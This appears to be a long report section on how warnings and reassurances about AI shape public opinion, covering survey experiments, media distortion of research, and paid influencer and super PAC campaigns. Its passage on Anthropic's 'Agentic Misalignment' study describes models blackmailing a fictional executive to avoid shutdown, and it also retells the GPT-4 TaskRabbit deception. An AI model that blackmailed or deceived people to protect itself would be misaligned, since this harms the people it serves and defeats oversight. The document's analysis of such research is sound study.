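Most experiments on AI risk test alarming messages. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, also tested reassuring ones, though they studied energy use rather than extinction. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI helps the environment, to read that it uses huge amounts of energy, or to read nothing. They attributed each text to either a scientist or a news outlet.

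People then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group's average was 8.5. Good news raised the rating by about 21 points, and bad news lowered it by about 29. Bad news also lowered expectations of what AI would do to humanity by about 10 points, although the text was about the environment. Good news had no such effect. The affect heuristic would explain why the bad news changed views beyond its topic. A simpler explanation is that the good news was mainly about efficient buildings and the bad news was about AI in general.

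Support for regulation changed much less than beliefs did. Bad news raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points on the same 200-point range. Good news lowered it by slightly less, and that drop could have been chance. Good news raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by about 15 points, perhaps because the text had praised that kind of technology. All the texts made people feel less well informed about AI and the environment, roughly the reverse of what happened at Harvard. People may become less sure of themselves when they learn that a question has another side.

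Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist affected only one of the many outcomes, people's interest in an AI-enabled fridge. But neither messenger had an obvious stake in the subject, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers would discount the same text if it came from OpenAI or a campaign group.

An earlier experiment by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, also varied the frame, meaning the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes. People who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including ones of menacing film robots, had no effect on their own but changed the effect of the text. Like Hou's result on wording, this suggests that a message's claims matter more than its style.

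In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people care more about a danger if it is close, as campaigners often assume. They told some of 2,440 American adults that AI would be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Overall, the forecasts increased concern about unemployment but not support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Nearer dates did not generally produce more concern, and only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the researchers suggest that people may have found the later date more believable. That headline overstates the result, because the study measured how much a forecast added to people's worry, and many were already worried.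 If the researchers are right about credibility, a warning that everyone may die by 2030 could persuade fewer people than one that allows more time.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about different dangers of AI on 1,063 Americans, repeatedly showing them four at a time and asking which was the most and which the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last overall. The researchers explain this partly through terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them. Evidence for the theory is weak. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of its central findings in 2022, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more concerned about extinction after reading about it.

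A message ranked last of six themes can still persuade people, because respondents had to pick a least compelling one. The ranking is good evidence about which message a campaigner should choose. However, the test did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, so it provides almost no evidence about how the public came to be worried.

### How long the effects last

These studies measured opinion in a single session or, at Harvard, a single evening, so they can't show whether the changes lasted. Research on political advertising suggests they may not have. Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised the timing and volume of television advertisements in a Texas governor's campaign and found that the advertisements changed voters' preferences a good deal at first, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week.

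Experiments can also underestimate the effect of warnings. Everyone Hoes and Gilardi recruited in 2024 had lived through the news coverage of 2023, so the experiments measured only the added effect of five more headlines. The first warning someone hears may change their beliefs far more than the hundredth, or repeated warnings may have effects that a single reading doesn't.

There is little other evidence. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, of which only 12.4%, or about 31, used survey experiments. Hardly any of the empirical studies dealt with artificial general intelligence, the kind of AI the extinction warnings are about.

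### Events and experience

If single messages have small effects, people's own experience of AI might explain more of their worry. Menon and Zhang's forecasts barely affected people's expectations about automation in 2024, yet the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose 7 points over the next two years. During that time, many people started using AI at work or read about layoffs.

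Pew Research Center found that Democrats accounted for nearly all of the rise in the share of people expecting fewer jobs. The share rose from 58% to 75% among Democrats and slipped from 70% to 68% among Republicans. If people were simply observing the labour market, both parties should have become more pessimistic. Democrats may be more likely to hold the office jobs that AI threatens, or they may have come to associate AI with Trump and his allies. Most of these surveys ask whether people fear losing work, so they don't show how opinion changes among those who have actually lost it to AI.

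It is just as hard to tell how using AI affects people's opinions. In *Trust, experience, and innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) found that experience with a chatbot, trust in science and support for precaution were among the main factors associated with how concerned Americans were and what concerned them. In Chapman University's survey, weekly users were less afraid than non-users, either because familiarity reduces fear, as Slovic's work would suggest, or because fear keeps people away from the technology. In an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, participants who read the bad news about energy said they were less likely to use AI in future, which supports the second explanation. To separate the two, researchers would need to give AI to a random group of non-users and compare them some months later with a similar group who still don't use it.

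Polls taken after the Hugging Face attack suggest that real incidents affect how often people think about AI more than what they think of it. An incident provides a real example, which warnings about extinction otherwise lack, and this may be why people then think of AI without a pollster prompting them.

Very few people experienced the attack themselves. Most heard about it from the news, often together with Jacob Coxon's post or Dario Amodei's essay. A voter who became frightened that month would have had trouble saying whether the attack or the warning had frightened them.

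## What news and social media do to a warning

Few people read the research behind a warning about AI. A company or university usually publishes a finding in a technical report, then condenses it into a blog post or press release. Reporters write stories from that summary, editors add headlines, and other people turn the stories into clips and reposts. People at each step decide what to keep, and they may drop the conditions on a result because these usually take more words to explain than the result does.

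### The 96% blackmail rate

On 20 June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 AI models from several companies working in fictional businesses. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from company email that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nolan calls 79% the lowest rate, but it is the lowest only among these five models. Anthropic reported 9% for OpenAI's o3 and 1% for o4-mini in a version of the scenario adapted for them.

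The researchers wrote that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces usually offer other ways out. They had never seen a model do this in actual use. According to *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026) ("Who is manufacturing our AI anxiety?"), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, no model blackmailed anybody in the control runs, where nobody threatened to shut it down and its goal did not conflict with the company's. Most coverage left this out. So the 96% figure measures how often two particular models chose blackmail in one contrived scenario, not how many AI models blackmail people or how likely an office assistant is to try it.

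In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the AI Security Institute doubt that such tests reveal much about how models normally behave. They distinguish capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do unasked. An actor's convincing performance as a gangster doesn't predict how he treats his friends. They compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, when excited researchers collected striking anecdotes without checking how often the same signs came up by chance.

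The criticism is right about the percentage but is a weaker objection to the experiment itself. A crash test helps engineers learn how cars fail even though it doesn't measure how often accidents happen. The Hugging Face attack a year later is better evidence of how models tend to behave than a scenario about a fictional affair, though the attack also began in a test.

Willison (2026), who blogs about AI, quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". One employee may not speak for the whole team, but the remark suggests that the researchers chose the scenario partly for how it would sound when retold. Whether that makes it propaganda depends on whether Anthropic gains from more worried policymakers.

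### What the headlines changed

Anthropic's subtitle was *How LLMs could be insider threats*. Nolan's headline in Fortune kept "up to" and the condition that someone had threatened the model, but left out that the workplace was fictional. TechCrunch's headline, *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* (Zeff, 2025), changed "could" to "will", which turned a test result into a forecast. eWeek's headline for *When AI Goes Rogue* (Harvey, 2025) changed "most" to "all", which is hard to reconcile with o4-mini's 1%. Futurism added an emotional response, calling the blackmail rate "astonishing" and the report "alarming".

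Smith's *Anthropic Study*, an article that the site gentic.news labels as AI-generated, changed what the percentage measured. Its headline, "96% of AI Models Chose Blackmail in Existential Threat Test", presents the rate at which one model misbehaved as the share of models that misbehaved, although 96% of 16 models isn't a whole number. The article also names the wrong version of Claude.

The most accurate headline came a month earlier, when Anthropic first described a similar test of Claude Opus 4 alone. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) used the word "ability", which is what such a test can show. Someone who saw only the headline of Nolan (2025), *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, would reasonably have thought that the fictional engineer in the test was a real person.

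Both Fortune and TechCrunch explained that the setting was artificial, so mainly people who read only the headline missed this. Journalists aren't always the ones who exaggerate. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities about health research with the original studies and the resulting news stories. When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the press release was accurate. Anthropic supplied both the caveats and some of the most quotable lines in the coverage, such as that the models had "calculated" blackmail "as the optimal path".

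Some critics think Anthropic wanted the publicity. Joseph Howley, a classicist at Columbia University, said the company got the "breathless coverage" of its clever models that it had hoped for (*Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*). But a company may stop publishing unpleasant test results if it expects each one to become a scandal. Goldman (2025), a Fortune reporter, argues that neither hiding the results nor turning each one into a "salacious headline" protects the public, and admits that nobody has worked out how to avoid both.

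A story in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 is an older example of how much a retelling can leave out. In it, the model tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-job site, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a visual puzzle for it. The New York Times later used the story in an article on how AI could destroy humanity. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and also did the browsing, which the model couldn't do.

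### The social amplification of risk

In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed a general account, the social amplification of risk, to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great alarm while others that kill many people cause very little. An event or finding gives off a signal, which passes through "stations" such as scientists, reporters, campaign groups, government agencies and friends. Each station selects part of the signal, interprets it and passes on a stronger or weaker version. Amplification is more likely when there is a lot of information, when people dispute or dramatise it, and when it has symbolic associations.

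According to the framework, people who receive a strong signal may then avoid a product, sue its maker or demand a law, and the effects can spread to companies and technologies not involved in the original event. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, but it led to stricter rules, higher costs and more public opposition for the whole American nuclear industry.

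The blackmail study had most of the features that strengthen a signal: a villain, a secret, a deadline and a resemblance to well-known films. Signals can also be too weak, as warnings about chatbots and vulnerable users were until the press covered Adam Raine's death.

The framework is hard to apply to extinction, because nobody can say whether the press has amplified a danger without knowing how large the danger is. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and someone who puts it at zero will disagree about whether a newspaper exaggerates, even if they agree about every fact in the article. Coverage of individual studies is easier to judge, since anyone can compare a headline with the experiment.

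### What the news covers

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 31,252 articles about AI from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, dating from January 2022 to October 2024. A language model identified 12,385 of them, about 40%, as mentioning harm, and the researchers checked samples of its output by hand. They then sorted the harms into seven categories.

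In the US articles that mentioned harm, the most common subject was economic, social and environmental damage, at 37.3%, followed by malicious use at 31.1%. Failures and limitations of AI systems appeared in 20.0%. That category includes both ordinary mistakes and machines that escape control, so extinction probably appeared in well under a fifth of these articles. Economic, social and environmental damage appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones.

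Allaham and colleagues also compared US outlets by political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias Fact Check. For outlets at the two ends of the site's scale, the table gives the share of harm-related articles that mentioned each subject.

| Subject | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental damage | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
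| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets paid more attention to discrimination than left-leaning ones, with examples that included chatbots biased against conservatives and Google's Gemini drawing the founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. On AI safety, the right-leaning examples concerned the annihilation of humankind, while the left-leaning ones concerned guardrails that were easy to break. Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were at the time. The coverage may have caused some of that worry, or editors may have been giving worried readers what they wanted.

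These contrasts in content are based on examples rather than counts. The right-leaning group contains only about 460 articles. The researchers could retrieve the text of only 17.5% of the articles they had links to, partly because of paywalls, so outlets that charge readers are under-represented.

*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The articles appeared well before ChatGPT, when companies were mostly promising benefits.

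Emily Bender complains that reporters treat insiders as the experts, which suggests that the habit has lasted, though she is giving her impression and has not counted cases. When Geoffrey Hinton defended Evan Hubinger's figure on the BBC, the presenter responded "Wow. Oh my god," according to Prospect, when she could have asked how he knew. Reporters who rely on the people who build AI will tend to pass on those people's hopes and fears with equally little checking.

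Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for the frames people use to make sense of AI. They combined computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts with interviews of AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They describe three recurring disputes: whether people design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge from sheer scale, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow down or speed up its development.

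Anthis and colleagues also warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people fall back on a familiar frame. In the blackmail study, for example, readers who think of AI as a tool see a program completing a story, while those who think of it as a mind see a threat. Anthis and colleagues set out to build a theory rather than test one, so their work is better for recognising these frames than for deciding which of them influences public opinion.

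There is much less research on the media than on attitudes. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 3.2% analysed news and 4.4% analysed social media.

### Feeds, videos and forums

On social media, software selects much of what people see, largely by predicting what they will react to. Twitter, now X, published part of its ranking code in 2023. In that code, the predicted chance that a user would reply to a post counted 27 times as much as the chance that they would like it. X has since changed its system, but under a rule like that, someone who replies to a warning to call it nonsense helps spread it.

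Negative wording also attracts readers. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) studied about 105,000 headlines from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for the same story on randomly chosen visitors. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word increased the click rate by 2.3%. The stories weren't about AI and the effect is small, but an editor who tests headlines every day will learn to favor negative words such as "blackmail".

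Longer formats leave more room for qualifications. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases, YouTube videos, TikTok videos and Reddit posts about language models in health, from December 2022 to December 2024. About 31% of the YouTube videos explained that these models generate new text, unlike a search engine, compared with under 3% of the news articles and 0.2% of the TikTok videos. But people on both YouTube and TikTok used more words that express certainty, such as "never" and "definitely", and fewer tentative words, such as "maybe".

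A video essay or a three-hour podcast can give a better account of an argument than a newspaper can, but it may leave out the other side. The hosts of All-In mostly agree with each other about the "doomers", and podcasts about AI safety often feature two people who agree about the risk of extinction. Clips from both kinds of show reach people who never hear the rest.

Forums differ mainly in who votes. LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, gives established members more voting power and lets readers mark a comment as well argued even if they disagree with it. That should help careful objections, but many regulars already think AI may kill everyone, so they are more likely to dispute an estimate of the risk than the premise that it exists. On Reddit, each community votes on its own posts. Zhou and colleagues found the widest range of emotional tone there, and cite earlier work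 in which communities centred on technology were especially polarised. X mixes all these groups, so an argument that LessWrong has discussed for fifteen years can be new to other users there.

### Why Coxon's post spread

Very few warnings about AI have spread as far as the resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, although Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and many others had given the same warning before him. This is true even though the post's view count overstates how many people read it, because X counts a view each time the post appears on someone's screen.

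He and several friends worked on the post's wording in a shared document, and he asked people to make the first reposts, according to Huxiu, which cites a CNN interview. He said he had not expected it to spread so widely. Elon Musk wrote that it "seems like a setup", and then called it a "psyop", arguing that a new account with hardly any original posts should not have had such reach. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, also saw signs of manipulation. Huxiu reports that neither they nor the people who took the post at face value produced evidence that could settle the matter. As the owner of X, Musk was unusually well placed to look for such evidence.

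So the post was slightly organised, as a book launch is. Friends can get a post its first few thousand views, but they can't make strangers share it for a week, and many well-funded campaigns never reach a hundredth of that audience. A hidden operation is still possible, but nothing Musk or Sweeney pointed to requires one to explain it.

Coxon's position as an insider can't be the whole explanation either. Hinton was far more eminent when he left Google in 2023, and Daniel Kokotajlo had risked more money in 2024. The difference by September 2026 was the Hugging Face attack, which gave reporters an event to connect with the warning. Ball suggests in Prospect that the post may have been "a final straw" for people who were already uneasy. Quinnipiac's polls from before the post give that some support, though Pew's do not.

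Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic and far more senior, probably helped the most. His reply the next day confirmed what had been one man's accusation, and it included a number. The post also suited the medium because it was short and personal and made a claim anybody could understand, and people who thought it was a fraud had as much reason to discuss it as people who believed it. With only one case, we can't tell how much each of these contributed.

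People then repeated Hubinger's number without its conditions, as they had with the 96%. Huxiu notes that he had also called the risk from current models low, and that his worry was future AI able to improve itself. Supporters of regulation preferred to quote "more than 10%" and opponents preferred to talk about a plot, so neither side had much reason to mention those conditions.

### Coverage that reassures

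Distortion in AI's favor is at least as easy to find. Zhou and colleagues found that most discussion of language models in health was positive and became more so over two years. News coverage was close to neutral, while posts on TikTok and YouTube were the most positive. One post, as the researchers paraphrased it, called chatbots "the doctors you can always trust". Only 3.3% of the TikTok videos and 6.2% of the Reddit posts mentioned that AI might damage the human side of care, such as the relationship between patients and doctors.

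News articles mentioned wrong or misleading information in 78.9% of cases, but usually as an isolated incident. AI has a lot to offer in health, so some of the optimism may be accurate. But a video that recommends a chatbot for a knee injury without mentioning that chatbots make mistakes is still poor risk communication, and viewers may act on it right away.

News coverage also drops the qualifications from reassuring claims. Huxiu criticises others for leaving out the limits of the blackmail study, yet it reports that the models would usually take a legitimate way out if they had one. In the passage that Nolan quotes, Anthropic's researchers wrote only that more options would increase the chance of a model finding another path.

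In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it believed internet text portraying AI as evil and determined to survive had caused the blackmail. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) calls this explanation plausible but perhaps incomplete. If Anthropic is right, the headlines of 2025 may have added to the problem, since they are now part of the internet text that companies train on.

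The company also announced that every Claude model since October 2025 had scored zero on the same test. That is good news, but a reader could misunderstand the zero as easily as the 96%. Anthropic had trained the newer models on stories in which an AI in a similar situation behaves well and explains why, so the zero may be weak evidence of how they would behave in a different situation.

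## Who pays for messages about AI, and whether audiences are told

Groups on both sides of the dispute pay people to talk about AI, with varying control over what is said. Some supply a script, so viewers can't tell from the creator's enthusiasm what the creator thinks. Others sponsor a segment of a programme and choose its subject and usually some of its claims. Others give grants with editorial freedom, which let recipients decide what to say, though the funder has probably picked someone whose views it already liked.

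Any of these arrangements can produce an accurate message. But people tend to trust an opinion more when they think somebody volunteered it, so it matters whether audiences know about the payment.

### The $5,000 videos

Leading the Future, which favours light regulation of AI, is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, is a dark-money group, meaning that it is politically active but need not name its donors. In October 2025 Build American AI was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state AI rules, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

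The following spring, the magazine WIRED reported that the group was also paying lifestyle influencers. The Russian news site The Insider summarises the findings in *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* ("American nonprofit paid for a social media campaign in support of AI"). In the campaign's first stage, the influencers praised American innovation. Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million followers on Instagram, posted on 1 April that the country must invest in its own technology. She marked the post as an advertisement but, according to WIRED, did not name the advertiser. By the time The Insider checked, the caption also mentioned a partnership with Build American AI.

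The second stage was about China. Marketing agencies offered creators $5,000 for a TikTok video and suggested what to say. In one sample text, the speaker says she has just learned how hard China is trying to overtake the United States in AI. She fears that China could get her children's personal data and take American jobs, and says she is on America's team. The opening is the most misleading part, because the creator would have learned this from the agency. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that the agencies also encouraged creators to talk about AI while cooking or looking after children, and that some creators refused because they disliked turning family videos into politics.

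The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, highlighted WIRED's finding that the agencies wanted "left-of-center" creators whose followers were mostly left-leaning women interested in family life. Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, so an industry campaign has more people to persuade among them.

The evidence for these offers is strong, because WIRED spoke to an employee of one agency and to several creators who had received them. The evidence about who funded the videos is weaker. Tech Oversight calls the network "OpenAI, Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz-funded", but OpenAI and Palantir told WIRED that they had not funded it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have given Leading the Future $25 million of their own money, and OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped to conceive the group, according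 to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). OpenAI's denial can be true and still give readers the wrong idea of how close the company's leaders are to the campaign.

Build American AI has also bought much of what it calls its "grassroots" support. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that it spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to help America "beat China" by leaving their contact details, and gathered at least 500,000 names, or about one for each dollar. Transformer has an indirect link to Dustin Moskovitz's money, but the spending figures come from Google and Meta. The people on the list chose to sign up, but its length reflects the advertising budget more than the number of Americans who want lighter rules. Brad Carson, who helps lead the rival network, calls it "vaporware".

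### What the Urban Legend links show

On 16 November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* described a larger and less open operation. The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, is an AI safety watchdog and therefore a party to the dispute. Reporter Philip Dowdell found that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" taken money over more than a year to post links to articles about AI. Most of the posts included no disclosure of payment.

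He counted at least two dozen campaigns, each promoting a different web page. The articles most often attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", or backed the Trump administration's position on China and AI chips, including Nvidia's sales to China. Others attacked "AI doomers". Only three articles took a cautious or pro-safety position.

Dowdell inferred the payments from the links. An influencer posts a shortened link, which briefly sends readers through an address at mycreator.studio before they reach the article. That address contains a code for the creator and the campaign, which makes it possible to count the clicks each creator brings in. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with such links, and most of the posts were unrelated to AI.

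He then connected the address to Urban Legend, a marketing company that recruits influencers. WIRED had identified another domain as Urban Legend's in 2022, and links from that domain were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. Many of the links also lead to pages whose addresses list "urban_legend" as the source of the visitor. The terms in an archived copy of the company's software from December 2023 promise creators fees for "Conversions", meaning clicks, sign-ups or donations. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links also invited her followers to become paid influencers, using a referral link to Urban Legend's website.

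This is good evidence that the posts belonged to Urban Legend's campaigns. An ordinary user might copy somebody else's tracked link once or twice, but that would hardly explain so many accounts sharing many such links. The evidence of payment is a little weaker, because Dowdell has no invoices or bank records, and a creator whose followers never clicked may have earned nothing.

The links give almost no indication of who hired Urban Legend, which is the question in Model Republic's headline. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Dowdell connects other campaigns to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to David Sacks, partly because they promoted articles by the group's senior policy adviser, Jordan Schachtel. But anyone can pay to promote an article without asking its author. Several campaigns served Nvidia's interests, such as by sharing an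 interview with Jensen Huang, now its former chief executive. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* acknowledges that nothing conclusively ties Nvidia to them.

The method also cannot show how common such payments are on each side, because it finds only Urban Legend's customers and would miss a safety group that hired a different agency. The three pro-safety articles are therefore evidence of which clients this right-wing agency attracts, but they provide little evidence about the market as a whole.

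Urban Legend declined to comment. Cybernews reports that Urban Legend seemed to change its redirects after the Midas Project contacted it. The company may have had something to hide, or it may only have wanted to stop its client list from leaking. Cybernews also dropped the word "likely" from its headline and wrote that dark-money groups had paid all the influencers, which Dowdell had not established. Retellings of the blackmail study left out its qualifications in the same way.

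Some of the articles were probably advertisements as well. Four of the five pieces from the site Trending Politics were labelled "Sponsored" on that site. Upward News, which sells what it calls "native editorial advertisements", ran an unsigned article praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China, and somebody created the first Urban Legend link to it within two and a half hours. A reader could follow an unlabelled paid post to an unlabelled paid article and think two people had independently reached the same opinion.

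Earlier work from the same publisher relied on weaker evidence. More than a dozen conservative influencers used suspiciously similar wording in posts against a bill to restrict chip exports to China, and Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, asked whether somebody had paid them. People in the same political camp also copy each other's lines without being paid, so similar wording needs to be backed by other evidence of payment, such as a tracked link. In September 2026 Model Republic also published an analysis of more than 10,000 posts attacking AI safety advocates. A collection that size can show who attacks them and how often, but the posts alone don't establish sponsorship, since plenty of people dislike the movement without being paid to.

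In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston link the super PAC's network to an anonymous X account called "Doomers are dumb". The account appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers, and it switched from generic jokes to AI in October 2025. It then argued constantly with another anonymous account, "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed AI sceptic that had started posting about AI on the day of the switch. If one payer was behind both accounts, it was inventing its own opponent, which would be worse than anything else critics have documented on either side. The matching dates suggest this but don't prove it, and Johnston works for the Midas Project.

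After reports that AI "journalists" were being used against the industry's critics, Leading the Future said that an outside vendor had used the platform without the group's knowledge and that it had dismissed the vendor. This explanation may become common. In the view of the newsletter Obsolete, which quotes the statement, the group was pretending not to know. Hiring through agencies makes such claims hard to judge, because the people who pay may really not know what their contractors do.

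### Creators on the safety side

Safety groups pay creators too, and mostly talk about it openly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post article, describes the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley. About a dozen experienced creators spent eight weeks there on condition that 60% of what they made in that time dealt with AI's effects on society. (The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, which the article mentions.)

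The rule sets the subject of the posts but not their conclusions. Posts about job automation count as much as posts about extinction, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, posts about AI mainly as it relates to work. Even so, a quota of posts about AI's effects will produce more worried posts than a quota about a subject such as new medicines. The speakers at the closing event also gave advice on how to talk about catastrophe.

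ControlAI, a British campaign group, buys sponsored videos. Everything on its own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration had 1.6 million. The group also sponsored a SciShow episode that had 1.8 million views. Hank Green, the author and YouTuber behind the science programme, told the Post that he takes the warnings seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. He has also interviewed critics of AI hype on his personal channel, without a sponsor.

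The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 creator projects and says on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. It has also put $8 million into its own campaign, which is a large sum for a safety group but only about 6% of what Leading the Future has raised. The Center for AI Safety also gives grants to creators. Some people refuse the money, as some did with the China videos. Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist with a popular YouTube channel, turned down a sponsorship from the safety side in September 2026.

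Editorial freedom doesn't guarantee restraint, because creators also want views. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the Berkeley audience that his video on Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. Donors who pay for reach will tend to end up funding people who have learned this tactic, even if the donors don't script the videos.

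### Reporters and publicists

Payments to journalists are more delicate because readers expect reporters to be impartial. The Dossier claims that the Tarbell Center pays the salary of the reporter who wrote NBC News's article about Humans First, a group that promotes AI safety to conservatives. According to The Dossier, NBC confirmed that staff of the Center for AI Safety had founded the group, and the Center for AI Safety has received more than $12 million from Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving. If so, Coefficient was helping to fund both the reporter's employer and the people he was writing about, and NBC's readers deserved to know.

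The Dossier calls the resulting article sympathetic to Humans First. But it also says the article confirmed the most damaging fact about the group, which a reporter working for the donors would have been inclined to omit. The Dossier has its own conflict of interest. It asks for subscriptions to keep its journalism free of "institutional donors", but Model Republic identifies Schachtel, who runs The Dossier, as an adviser to Innovation Council Action, whose donors are secret.

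A publicist may also have helped with the most famous warning of the year, Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Coxon had said that friends helped him word it. Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, later reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had worked with him on media appearances. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarises the evidence, which consists of two unnamed sources and an email in which the firm tried to book an interview for him on 9 September, the day after the post.

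The firm's clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, but also Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who is dismissive of talk of extinction. Nobody has shown who paid for the work, or whether anybody did. Using a publicist is sensible when many journalists are calling. But Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, and Coxon answered "Not at all". If Pirate Wires is right, that was untrue, and the September publicity was more organised than the work of a few friends with a shared document.

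### Super PAC advertisements

Most of the money goes into elections. Koltai (2026) reports in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, that Leading the Future has taken in $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. It has given $20 million each to Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and American Mission, which addresses Republicans.

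Its main opponent is Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic. The two networks are built in much the same way. Public First Action has given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC that supports Democratic candidates, and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans.

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns from the 2026 midterms and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The same donors paid for both. Anthropic's money also helped pay for advertisements that were friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience.

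Such advertisements influence politicians. They can't be shaping what voters think about AI, so their cost doesn't belong in a total for pro-AI or anti-AI propaganda. Al Olszewski lost a Republican congressional primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC backed by Brockman spent $877,000 on advertisements in the race. He may have lost for other reasons, but the next candidate in Montana will have noticed what happened. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and unspent money can also make legislators careful.

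Neither side is transparent, though they conceal different things. A voter who sees the name Think Big can, with some patience, use public filings to trace the money to Leading the Future and then to the Brockmans. On the other side, the trail ends at Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Anthropic announced its gifts, but the Los Angeles Times reports that the network has received millions more from people whose identities are not public. Public First Action also presents itself as an opponent of "Big Tech", which Transformer finds somewhat hypocritical because Anthropic, the group's only disclosed donor, was then worth $380 billion.

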